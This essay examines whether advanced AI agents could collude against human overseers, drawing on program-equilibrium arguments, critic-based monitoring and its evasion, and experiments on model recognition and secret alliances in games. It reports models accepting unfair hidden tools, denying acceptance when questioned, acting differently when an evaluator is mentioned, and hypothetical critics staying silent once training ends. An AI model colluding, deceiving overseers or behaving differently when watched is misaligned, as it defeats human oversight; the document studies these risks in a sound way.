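An older philosophical argument also supports cooperating with similar agents. An agent facing a very similar opponent might reason that the opponent will probably make the same choice it does, so it should cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes this reasoning and notes that AI agents may often be in this position, because many of them run on the same model.

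| Basis for cooperation | What each agent must have | Must the agents be alike? | Ability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | The other's full code | Yes, to the letter | Comparing two files |
| Proof | The other's full code | No, but their systems of logic must share a suitable common core | Proving what the other will do |
| Simulation | A copy of the other that it can run | No | Enough computing power to run it |
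| Similarity | A signal it can trust | Yes, in how they decide | Very little |

Every row requires some form of transparency, but only the two middle rows require much ability. Coalitions based on likeness would tend to form between copies or relatives of the same model, whether strong or weak.

AIs may become more alike as they become more capable, though. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis describes the argument that bad reasoners each make their own mistakes, while good reasoners increasingly think alike. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more on wrong answers, so models do become more alike in at least one way. But giving the same wrong answer on a test is weak evidence that two models would make the same choice when one could gain by betraying the other.

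### Whether neural networks could verify each other

Current AI models are neural networks with billions of learned values, which nobody wrote as readable instructions. Yudkowsky calls them "giant inscrutable matrices" and thinks people have no idea what goes on inside them. The first premise therefore requires AIs to understand networks that he thinks people are nowhere near understanding.

Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, doubts that this will matter early on. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano expects the first AIs that could cooperate dangerously to be too messy to analyse as code, so they would have to study each other's behaviour with the same kinds of tools and reasoning that people use. The disagreement is about timing, as Christiano agrees that if extremely powerful AIs with bad goals were already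 running on a server farm, people would have very little chance of keeping control.

There are practical obstacles too. A network that reads another network of the same size needs an input at least as large as itself, but most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. In 2023 Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no successful attempt to train general-purpose networks to do this. An agent must also know that the code it sees is actually running and that the developer won't soon replace it. Barasz and colleagues asked whether their theorems imply that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate and answered "no, not yet", partly because the theorems assume a perfectly reliable exchange of code. Eleven years later, Hammond and colleagues still described many results of this kind as theoretical.

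But verification doesn't have to be perfect. In Yudkowsky's argument, AIs can reason about each other's code in terms of probabilities. Suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma above agree to cooperate only with agents that keep the same agreement, and each judges the other correctly with probability q. Keeping the agreement earns 1 + 2q points on average, and always defecting earns 4 − 3q, so keeping it is better if q is above 60%. If a player that cooperates alone loses 20 points instead of getting nothing, q must be above about 91%. A plot against an overseer is more like this second case, because a conspirator may be shut down if its partner reports it.

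Ruthenis goes further and calls code inspection and the argument from similar reasoning "totally unnecessary" for AIs to ally. History supports the claim that rivals can cooperate without either. European governments that distrusted each other agreed on rules for claiming African territory at Berlin in 1884–85, and no African state took part. But history doesn't support the claim that strong powers reliably side with each other. They have also taken weaker allies against each other, as Britain and France did with Native American nations in the Seven Years' War.

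### Whether they would have a reason to

Being able to coordinate doesn't give an agent a reason to do it. Suppose two AIs each expect 10 points if they carry on as instructed, 50 if they overthrow their overseers and split the gains, and nothing if they try and fail. They do better on average by plotting if the chance of success is above 20%. If each expects 60 points from carrying on, even a plot certain to succeed would leave them worse off. Yudkowsky's paperclip and staple makers are in the first situation, because people would never give either of them anything close to half the universe.

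AIs with different goals can still become partners. An AI that wants paperclips and one that wants staples compete for the same metal, but both may prefer half of it to being switched off. A common obstacle is enough to unite them, as in Vinacke's contests between groups. Giving AIs different goals will therefore not prevent them from cooperating unless each would rather lose everything than see the other gain.

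What each AI wants matters more than whether it can read the others' code. Christiano observes that AIs would try to cause trouble only if people had already failed at important parts of alignment, the task of giving AIs the goals their developers intend. If some of the 20 superintelligences cared about people, they would have a reason to side with humanity even if they could read the others' code perfectly. So the argument shows what very capable AIs might be able to achieve if they already had a reason to ally against humans, but it can't show by itself that they would do so.

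Agents with a shared interest can still fail to agree. Hammond and colleagues cite tests in which 15 language models shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time, although they would all have gained from preserving it. Models have become much better since those tests in 2024, but some bargaining failures have causes other than a lack of skill.

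For example, two AIs could earn 100 points together. One would earn either 20 or 70 alone, with equal chances, and only it knows which. The other would earn nothing alone and has to make a single offer. If it offers slightly more than 20, its partner accepts half the time and it expects about 40 points. If it offers slightly more than 70, its partner always accepts but it keeps only about 30. The low offer is its best choice, so the deal fails half the time even though both could have gained. Greater intelligence wouldn't change this calculation. Hammond and colleagues also argue that such failures come from strategic incentives and that general advances in AI may not fix them. Reading each other's code could help by revealing what the partner would earn alone, so transparency is again the deciding factor.

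Larger groups have the further problem of agreeing on an outcome. Tennenholtz proved that programs that read each other can sustain any outcome in which every player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. These include unfair outcomes as well as fair ones, so the theorem doesn't predict which one the players will settle on. Barasz and colleagues found it harder to imagine three agents agreeing how to split a prize that goes to any majority than two agents agreeing to cooperate. This is the same problem as in the majority game with an empty core.

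### Whether they would keep their agreement

In Yudkowsky's version, capable AIs don't betray each other because each has checked that the other won't. FairBot is an example of how this could work for a single decision. But an alliance against people might last much longer, and during that time a developer could retrain one partner or give it far more computing power. If Acemoglu and colleagues' model applies, the weaker partner should foresee this and refuse to join unless the two will stay close enough in strength.

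The new superintelligence hidden in the staple maker's design would avoid the problem, because it could enforce the division. But the two AIs would have to be able to build a system that both could trust. Without such an enforcer, they would depend on the same things people do, such as reputation and the prospect of future dealings. These don't always work, and language models running simulated businesses have already broken truces with each other.

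Power can also make agreements less fair. Hammond and colleagues warn that the ability to make binding commitments could help an AI threaten others as well as reassure them. They also expect collusion to undermine safety methods that depend on AIs working against each other. Their examples of unequal power mostly concern harms other than collusion, such as a few powerful actors taking control of shared resources or poorer firms being driven out of a market. A capable agent could cause both without an ally of similar strength.

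### What designers can prevent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, argues that people can stop AIs from colluding by arranging how they work together. Drexler set out this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), defended it in the 2022 post *Applying superintelligence without collusion*, and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, with comments from 2025. Drexler proposes dividing large tasks among specialised systems, so that some suggest plans, others criticise them, and people make the choices with AI advice. The question then becomes when collusion would be a losing strategy even for a selfish superintelligence.

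| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | Why designers might want the harder condition anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Few agents need to join | Many need to join | Competing systems give better answers |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal spoils it | Any one of several critics can expose a bad answer |
| The agents share histories and goals | Their histories and goals differ | Proposers and critics have opposing tasks |
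| Any agent can contact any other | Messages pass through few channels | Fewer connections mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
| They meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | They decide once and see little | Models that don't change give more stable results |
| They all know these facts | They don't | Each system needs only the information for its own task |

These conditions fit the theory of program equilibrium well. Designers can't easily make a very capable AI less capable without losing its benefits, but they can stop AIs from seeing each other's code, limit what they know about each other, and use dissimilar models. These measures remove the transparency and similarity that the constructions above depend on.

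The probabilities in Drexler's argument depend heavily on how diverse the AIs are. Suppose a plot needs the silence of ten critics, and each would stay silent with probability 90%. If they decide independently, all ten stay silent only 35% of the time. If they are copies of one model and always decide alike, the chance is still 90%. Using models from ten developers would help less than it seems if the models have all learned to think in similar ways. Yudkowsky would also expect superintelligences' decisions not to be fully independent, because each takes account of what the others will probably do.

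Drexler's conditions also require someone to control the whole system. A company that asks ten models to review a design can control what each one sees. Nobody has that control when agents from many companies trade repeatedly on the open internet, and the AI Village's agents talk freely in shared chats. Drexler's case is strongest for AIs that people use to check other AIs, and much weaker for mixed populations that nobody designed.

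Christiano's answer relies on training instead. Developers train networks with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to improve its score. If they reward a critic for finding real faults in another AI's proposals, training will favour critics that find them, whatever the critic might gain by staying silent. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues that Yudkowsky's argument holds only if both of two separate claims are true: that the AIs will want to cooperate, and that training for competition won't produce useful checks.

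An AI trained to report faults in other AIs' work might still side with them later. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that a sufficiently capable AI might score well in training whatever its goals, because doing so preserves its influence. Such an AI could report every fault during training and keep quiet later, when a plot might succeed. Using AIs as critics also requires someone to judge whether their objections are right. Christiano thinks checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one, while Yudkowsky thinks people can't tell whether a superintelligence's plans would have good consequences. How long people can keep judging these objections, with help from other AIs, may matter more than whether AIs can read each other's code.

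### Observations that would favour each side

One test of Yudkowsky's argument would be to let models from different developers inspect each other before playing a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the argument is right, cooperation should rise with ability, and weaker models with the same access should be unable to join in that cooperation. If copies of a weak model cooperate as reliably as copies of a strong one while unrelated strong models don't, similarity explains the cooperation better than ability does.

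Drexler's view implies that adding independent critics or restricting communication will reduce collusion even among the most capable models. Evidence that these measures work on weak models but steadily lose their effect as models improve would support Yudkowsky's view.

To test Christiano's view, researchers could plant known faults in one AI's work and train a rival to report them. If he is right, the rival should keep finding the faults as both systems improve. Researchers would also have to measure how many faults the rival reports when it believes that training is over and nobody is checking, because a colluding rival would have the most reason to stay silent then.

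## Whether models recognize one another and judge each other's ability

The superintelligences Yudkowsky describes could read each other's code, but today's agents see only each other's messages and results. An agent can therefore judge a partner by the name it uses, how it writes or how well it performs.

### Recognizing a model by its writing

*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested interlocutor awareness, its term for a model's ability to infer who it is dealing with. Nine models from five families (GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) answered six kinds of question. Maths and coding problems showed how they reasoned, summaries and chat replies showed their style, and questions about elections and moral dilemmas showed the preferences they expressed. Models then read one answer at a time and picked its family from a list that included "cannot identify".

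Models were best at identifying text from their own family, but their scores were low. On maths answers, GPT models identified their own family with an F1 score of 0.37, where 1 is perfect. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high. Here, precision is the share of texts labelled "GPT" that came from GPT, and recall is the share of GPT's texts that the model labelled "GPT".

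Many models were also more than 90% accurate on texts from their own family, but a model can achieve that by naming its own family nearly every time. Two of the nine models were GPTs, so a model that always answered "GPT" would have a recall of 100%, a precision of about 22% and an F1 of 0.36 on GPT texts. In a follow-up check, GPT models scored about 0.35 on their own family and at most 0.07 on any other, as they would if they almost always answered "GPT". Claude models seem to have told families apart better, scoring 0.42 on Claude, 0.41 on GPT and 0.26 on Mistral.

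Models built for step-by-step reasoning scored 2 to 6.5 points higher than others at identifying families other than their own. They may be better at spotting patterns, or their training data may be more recent. Familiarity clearly mattered, since models correctly identified the family 33.8% of the time for models released before their own training data ended, but only 14.9% of the time for newer ones. Random guessing among the five families would be correct 20% of the time.

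In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten models had the harder task of picking the exact author of a text from a list of all ten. They were right between 10% and 11% of the time, where chance is 10%. They attributed 97.7% of the longer texts to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts overall.

The best current models are far better at identifying who wrote a text. In November 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs (*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*). They asked five models to name the author of each text without a list of candidates.

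| Model guessing | Right lab, texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Right lab, texts from eight other labs | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Opus 5.5 even recognized the labs behind two models released after it, so a lab's style can carry over from one model to the next. Sol and DeepSeek mostly answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" regardless of the text they read, much like the models in the 2025 study. Sol is also a strong model, so strength alone doesn't guarantee that a model can recognize which lab is behind a text.

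Writing style can also mislead an agent that is trying to identify Claude. Fable, Opus and Argon each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Anthropic has accused both models' developers of training on Claude's outputs, which could have passed on its style.

### From family to ability

None of these tests measures whether models can judge an author's ability. Recognizing Anthropic's style is not enough for an agent to tell whether it is talking to the company's largest model or its smallest. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and it usually named an older model from the same lab.

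Choi and colleagues came closer to testing ability when they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to place each of four models in one of four size ranges. Sonnet was right 75% of the time about Claude 3.5 Haiku and 15% to 25% of the time about the other three, compared with 25% for random guessing. But the study's list of models has a question mark for Haiku's size, so it isn't clear which answer counted as right.

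Models can learn more about another model's ability from its name than from its writing style. Bai and colleagues read the reasoning behind their models' guesses and found that the models often described GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as top-tier and credited them with the best writing. They also took "mini" or "flash" in a name as a sign of a weaker model. The models therefore had a rough ranking of names and sometimes guessed a name from how good a text seemed. But the ranking can be out of date. For example, GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that "gpt-5" couldn't be the author because no such model had been released.

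In another experiment by Choi and colleagues, knowing a partner's name improved cooperation. A sender model explained a maths problem to a solver model, which saw only the explanation. When the researchers told the sender who the solver was, weaker solvers such as Mistral 7B became up to 10% more accurate, while the accuracy of the strong solvers Qwen-3 and DeepSeek R1 barely changed. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote Mistral more detailed explanations that nearly gave away the answer.

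This suggests that senders can identify which models need more help, but there are other explanations. The instructions told senders to consider the solver's capabilities, and the strong solvers had less room to improve. The experiment also never gave senders a false name for the solver. If telling a sender that Mistral was DeepSeek R1 had removed the gain, that would have been much stronger evidence that senders were using information about the named model.

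An agent could use the same knowledge for its own benefit. When they knew which model was judging, most models wrote answers that the judge preferred. But knowing a target model's name did not significantly help them get it to break its safety rules.

### Learning from results

An agent that works with a partner repeatedly can judge the partner's ability without knowing its name, by tracking how often it succeeds. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that handed 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two partners. One partner answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, the agent saw how often it had used each partner and how well each had done.

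GPT-4, GPT-5 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B all tended to settle on one partner within a few rounds and stay with it, often choosing the worse one. The choice was hard partly because the partners were close in ability. Even if an agent gave each partner 25 questions, the worse one would score higher about one time in five. But the agents rarely asked even that many.

The researchers then let four different models choose whom to consult on hard science questions. GPT-5 chose Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. The other two models were also small, so Qwen may have been the best partner available, but GPT-5 had hardly tried the others. In a separate task, ten copies of Qwen each held different documents, and different copies had the relevant documents for different questions. Agents that chose their own partners did worse on this task than agents with random partners.

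Results improved considerably when a simple formula gave extra credit to partners the agent had rarely tried. A developer could build such a formula into an agent's scaffold, so a model that chooses partners poorly on its own may still choose well as part of a finished agent.

Agents must also act on what they learn about each other. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss problems for four rounds and then vote. On five benchmarks, the teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member. In a sea-survival exercise where one model had all the expert information, telling the team which model was the expert helped only modestly. The other members tended to seek a compromise between the expert's view and their own.

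Pappu and colleagues conclude that these teams have more trouble using expertise than identifying it. That doesn't show that the teams had already identified the expert, because a team that doesn't listen to its expert gains little from learning who that expert is. Either way, agents that average everyone's opinions are not yet acting as if they had sorted their partners into strong and weak.

### Whether recognition changes treatment

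Research on favouritism began with models judging their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models had some ability to tell their own texts from those of other models and people, and that this ability went along with a preference for their own texts. That year, Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition. Their models picked whichever answer seemed best, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

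Much of the apparent favouritism came from judges' uncertainty about the right answer. A judge that can't solve a problem may guess and choose a wrong answer, which will sometimes be its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated four earlier studies, including Panickssery's, and compared how often a judge chose its own wrong answer with how often it chose another model's equally wrong answer. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

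The remaining self-preference may grow with ability. On one test of helpfulness, judges from the Qwen2.5 family with 3 billion parameters or fewer showed no real self-preference, while it was 5 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 12 for the 32-billion-parameter judge. This is only one family on one test, but a coalition among strong agents would need this trend.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that model judges favoured their own answers more strongly when they recognized them as their own. On a coding test, self-preference for recognized answers reached 1.88, where 1 means none. This doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference, because a judge may recognize an answer by the same features that make it seem right.

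Models may also prefer AI-written text in general, not only their own. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between descriptions of products and scientific papers. The models mostly favoured descriptions by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 over those by people. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analysed those results and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. A general preference for AI-written text could put people at a disadvantage, but it wouldn't lead strong agents to choose each other over weak ones.

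The name a model is given has a much clearer effect. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked models to match good and bad words with the names of two models. GPT-4o showed no preference between GPT and Gemini when used through OpenAI's developer interface, where it has no built-in instruction identifying which model it is. When the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT, 94% of its answers favoured GPT, compared with 0.2% when they falsely told it that it was Gemini.

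Names also affect which agents agree with each other in groups. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, formed groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families. Each group had to elect a leader or agree on which members to remove, and no agent gained anything by supporting its own family. The researchers scored how closely clusters of agreeing agents matched the families, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match). Groups scored 0.02 to 0.08 when agents couldn't see family names and 0.24 to 0.76 when they could.

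The groups also split along false family names and arbitrary colours, so labels caused the split even without a shared style or a family's reputation. Visible names lowered the agents' success rate from 96% to 81%. All the models were fairly small and had publicly downloadable weights, so stronger models may behave differently.

Labeling an agent with a well-known model's name can reduce its influence. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the participants had no labels, but only 6.9% of the time when they were labeled as GPT models, even though Bai's models ranked GPT at the top. The rate was 16.4% when the labels named the model's own family, but the increase over no labels wasn't statistically significant. Most of these effects disappeared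 when the models reasoned before answering, so capable agents that reason at length may be less sensitive to labels.

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports that a group label alone produced 6 to 9 points of favouritism, and that ten rounds of shared history added almost nothing. But when the researchers showed agents a history in which their group favoured outsiders, agents on all 15 models favoured outsiders too. An individual agent's reputation could also override the label, if the model could keep track of it.

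### The best-supported route

The strongest evidence is that agents respond to stated names. When researchers changed a name but kept the same underlying model, the agents' behaviour changed. But names can be false, and these experiments mostly show agents siding with their own name, which would group a strong model with its weaker relatives rather than with strong models from other labs.

The best current models can reliably tell from writing style which of the three leading labs a text's author comes from. It is less clear that agents act on this information. Desai and colleagues asked their models directly who had written a text, whereas an agent in a negotiation would have to raise the question itself and then act on the answer. Without labels, Del Giudice and colleagues' groups showed no sign of splitting by model family, although models found text from their own family slightly more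 predictable.

Performance is the most direct evidence of ability, and agents can use it even when a partner's name is hidden or false. But they have used it worse than other kinds of evidence, settling on a partner too early or giving an expert's view too little weight. A stronger test would give agents partners of very different ability, shuffle the partners' names and let the agents see everyone's results. Their choices would then show whether they recognize ability from results or just favour certain names.

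Hiding names stopped the splits among small models, but it may not be enough for agents running on Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, which can usually tell from a single text whether a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google wrote it. Keeping participants in a market anonymous might also require rewriting their messages in a common style.

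## Games in which AI agents choose allies

If capable agents favour each other, they should choose each other when they can pick their own partners. Zeng and Rudzicz ran the most direct test of this so far. They recorded separately whom an agent picked, whether that partner agreed, and what the two then did. Their GPT-4.1 agents repeatedly invited Claude into alliances, which Claude refused.

### How the offer works

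Most of the offers came in Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game for four players. Each round has a target card, such as the queen. Players take turns laying one to three cards face down and claiming they are all targets, and only the next player may challenge the claim. A player caught bluffing pulls the trigger of a simulated revolver with one bullet in six chambers. If the claim was true, the challenger pulls it instead. Players earn points for surviving, for catching bluffs and for emptying their hand unchallenged, so a player benefits from having an ally who plays next and never challenges.

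One agent is offered a secret tool, either a private message channel to one partner or a set of strategic hints that only the two of them can see. In the standard wording, the agent reads that the tool will help them "eliminate other players more effectively" and that it is unfair to the others. The agent can refuse without penalty, or accept and invite a partner, who must also agree.

Claude refused the printed invitation, although it is much pushier than the offer. The invitation promises "an unbeatable advantage", describes the alliance as a way of "ensuring your source code survives", and doesn't mention unfairness.

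### Whom the models picked

Zeng and Rudzicz sorted their twelve models into three groups of four: small open-weight models, larger open-weight models, and models tested through a provider's interface. Agents chose partners from their own group. In the last group, which included the best-known models, three of the four had a clear favourite.

| Model with the offer | Usual partner for the hints | Hint offers that became alliances | Channel offers that became alliances |
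|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (97%) | 3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (95%) | 5% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 (99%) | 97% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None (refused every offer) | 0% | 0% |

If the choices were random, each of the three candidates would get a third of them. The researchers shuffled the order of the candidates for every offer, so the order can't explain the favourites. The preference for Claude was weaker with the message channel, and GPT-4.1 then chose it 70% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 77%.

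The channel offer printed in the appendix lists each candidate with its model name, as in "Mike (mistral-7b)", so the agents didn't have to work out which model each candidate was. The printed hint offer has no such list, although offers include the candidates according to the paper's description of the method. It is therefore less clear what the agents saw in the hint condition, where preferences were strongest.

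Some of GPT-4.1's explanations do mention ability. In one, it chose Claude as a player "likely to be logical and strategic", and in another it called Gemini a strong partner. Zeng and Rudzicz searched 40 of its explanations for phrases about a partner's capability or compatibility and found them in 17. But their search also matched any word beginning with "coordinat", so it would count an explanation that only mentioned coordinating with someone.

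The models didn't consistently choose the strongest ally. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek favoured Claude, the newest of the four models, which is consistent with choosing by strength. But Gemini passed over Claude for GPT-4.1, a version more than five months older. Weaker models also had strong preferences. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, gave all its offers to a single partner. A model can therefore have a strong preference without having judged any other model's ability.

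The grouping is a bigger problem because no agent had to choose between a clearly strong partner and a clearly weak one. GPT-4.1, for example, could choose Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek, but not Mistral 7B. Even a preference of 97% therefore can't show that strong models leave weak ones out.

The table also shows how much one refusal can matter. If each of the four models were equally likely to receive the hint offer, about 26% of offers would lead to an alliance. Over 90% of those alliances would be between Gemini and GPT-4.1, and none would include the most popular partner. Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that a group's safety depends on which models are in it as well as on how often each one refuses.

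### What makes a model refuse

Claude's refusals depended on how the researchers described the tool. A neutral version still said that the channel was private and the other players didn't know about it, but left out the unfairness and the talk of fighting opponents. With this version, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, the only other model that had refused the standard offer, accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time.

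Claude didn't accept every tool that sounded harmless. With similar neutral wording, it accepted a tool for analysing play 0% of the time and a tool for general advice 37% of the time, although both were open to every player. It had also refused two tools that the researchers explicitly described as fair, so concern for fairness can't fully explain its behaviour.

Naming the ethical problems had more effect on bigger models. When the offer listed them, the larger open-weight models and those in Claude's group accepted at most 16% of the time. Mistral 7B and two 8-billion-parameter Llama models still accepted 55% to 100% of the time, though the small Qwen model always refused. If strong models in a mixed population were similarly reluctant, they would form fewer alliances with each other than they would under random pairing.

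For some models, much of the willingness to join an unfair alliance came from the goal they had been given. The standard rules told agents to maximise their survival and points. Without that instruction, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14% and DeepSeek's to 24%, while the open-weight models behaved as before. GPT-4.1 still accepted the channel every time, and Gemini accepted both tools.

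Zeng and Rudzicz later repeated the offers with four newer models.

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Hints, described as unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Most of these models refused openly unfair offers more often than most of the older models had, but nearly all of the difference disappeared when the offers were worded neutrally. Oddly, Opus 5 always accepted the unfair channel but never the unfair hints. When the prompt added that an outside evaluator could inspect the decision, it accepted the channel only 20% of the time. Sonnet 5 refused every tool whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, even one that couldn't see the decision.

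The researchers then asked models that had accepted a neutral offer whether they had done so. Three of the four sometimes denied it, 72 times in 456 tests, and kept the tool in 65 of those cases. Nearly all the denials came when the questioner could see only the model's report, not the record of its decision. Sonnet 5 always denied it in that situation, but it also denied accepting most of the fair tools, so it wasn't specifically hiding collusion. Opus 5 never denied it.

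These follow-up results cover acceptance and honesty but don't show which allies the newer models picked. They suggest that capable models will still join secret alliances when nobody points out the harm, but it's unclear whether they would join them with each other.

### What the alliances did to the other players

Only the four small models played full games with the tools. Besides Liar's Bar, they played Cleanup, in which agents earn a point for each apple they collect. Pollution builds up in a shared river, and apples stop growing unless an agent cleans it. Agents can also zap a neighbour to freeze it for five steps.

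The table gives average points per player per game before and after two of the four players allied.

| Game and tool | Allies before | Allies after | Outsiders before | Outsiders after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, channel | 10.3 | 31.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Liar's Bar, hints | 11.9 | 21.9 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Cleanup, channel | 6.8 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Cleanup, hints | 6.4 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |

Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of collusion requires that the colluders gain and their victims lose. Each game clearly shows only one of these. In Liar's Bar, the allies gained a great deal, but the outsiders scored about as much as before. Zeng and Rudzicz count the outsiders as harmed because they averaged 3.06 points in games with the channel and 3.89 in matching games without any tool. But the same outsiders had averaged only 2.99 before the alliance began, so the alliance probably didn't cause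 the gap. The outsiders did fall far behind in the ranking, which matters because the highest total wins.

In Cleanup the outsiders lost almost everything, while the allies' scores didn't change significantly, though Zeng and Rudzicz point out that the allies' running totals rose above those in games without tools. The allies zapped about as often as before, roughly 65% of the time, but in the games the paper illustrates they never hit each other. They also played clumsily, sometimes waiting beside an apple they could have picked in order to freeze an opponent.

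Allies in Liar's Bar sent 1,869 secret messages, of which 80% revealed the sender's cards and 74% promised not to challenge the partner. The share of plays that allies challenged fell from 98% to 31%. Zeng and Rudzicz say that no prompt asked for these promises. However, the invitation to share hints made the partner commit to never challenging its ally, and the channel invitation used the same template. The agents may therefore have been repeating an earlier promise. One player, Luke, agreed to "take down Lily and Luke", so the agents didn't always keep track of who was on their side.

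The pair that allied in Liar's Bar, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, had already been scoring more than three times as much as the other two players. This is weak evidence that strong agents ally with each other, because once one of the two had the offer, a random choice of partner would have produced the same pair a third of the time. The allies also would not have ranked highest by model version, since one of their opponents was Llama 3.1 8B, a newer version of Llama 3 8B. In Cleanup, Mistral teamed up with Llama 3.1 when offered the channel and with Qwen when offered the hints.

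### Whom agents consult in a larger network

In bigger groups, agents can favour strong partners without forming fixed pairs. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let agents build a network of contacts while they worked on shared questions. Each agent held one of five snippets of evidence, so it needed help from others to find a good answer.

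Every network contained two types of agent, which differed in their model or their assigned role. Each network started with two agents of each type and grew over 100 steps, with a new agent joining in about half of the steps. The paper describes networks of 100 agents, but its default settings would produce about 54.

At each step, a program picked up to three agents to contact others. Each wrote a paragraph to persuade its target to work with it. The target could refuse, or grant some amount of text, further rounds of conversation and reasoning effort. These grants set the strength of the link. Each agent's prompt included the other's model name and role, and the target's prompt included an instruction to decide by how reliable the other agent seemed.

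Stronger models generally became more influential than weaker ones in the same network. This was true of GPT-4.1 paired with GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with an 8-billion-parameter model. Commercial models also tended to beat much smaller open-weight models from other developers. The size of the advantage varied between tasks.

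An agent's role could reverse the advantage of a stronger model. When every agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, those told to explain gained more influence than those told to verify, and those told to argue for a position gained more than those told to oppose it. The researchers then gave the stronger model to agents in the less popular roles, but agents in the popular roles still gained more influence on the weaker model. An agent looking for help may therefore respond more to another agent's role than to its capability.

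This kind of influence differs from the advantage of a secret alliance because all the agents were trying to answer the same questions, so a link to a strong agent could help the whole network. Over five rounds of communication, correct answers spread when the influential agents were reliable, and false claims spread when they weren't. Weaker agents might end up with fewer links, but no agent was trying to take anything from them.

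### How much the program contributed

Zhang and Krishnamurthy present the links as the agents' own decisions, but the agents could respond only to the partners that the program put forward, and it gave popular types more chances. It first chose a type and then picked an agent of that type at random. The chance that the next agent to make contact would be a strong one was

(W_s + 1.5n_s) / (W + 1.5n)

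where W is the total strength of all links so far, W_s is the strength of those that strong agents initiated, n is the number of agents, and n_s is the number of strong ones. Each step adds 3 units to W. After 100 steps, W is 300 and 1.5n is about 81, so past links count for nearly 80% of the choice and the number of agents for the rest.

A small preference can grow under this rule. Suppose half the agents are strong and every target gives a strong agent's request 1.5 times as much weight as a weak agent's. If the program chose agents without regard to past links, strong agents would initiate about 55% of the total link strength. Under the actual rule and the paper's settings, their share would rise to about 62% in the long run. Without the preference, the same rule would give them 50% on average. So the rule can more than double an existing lead, but it can't by itself be the reason the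 stronger model wins in one network after another. In any single network, though, a lead that began by luck can last a long time.

The paper's comparison with random networks doesn't show how much of the inequality in links comes from the agents' decisions. Its networks had a few highly connected members, unlike a standard random graph, in which every link is equally likely. But agents that join early have more time to collect links, so some inequality would appear even if targets decided by tossing a coin. A better comparison would keep the program's rule and replace the agents' decisions with coin tosses.

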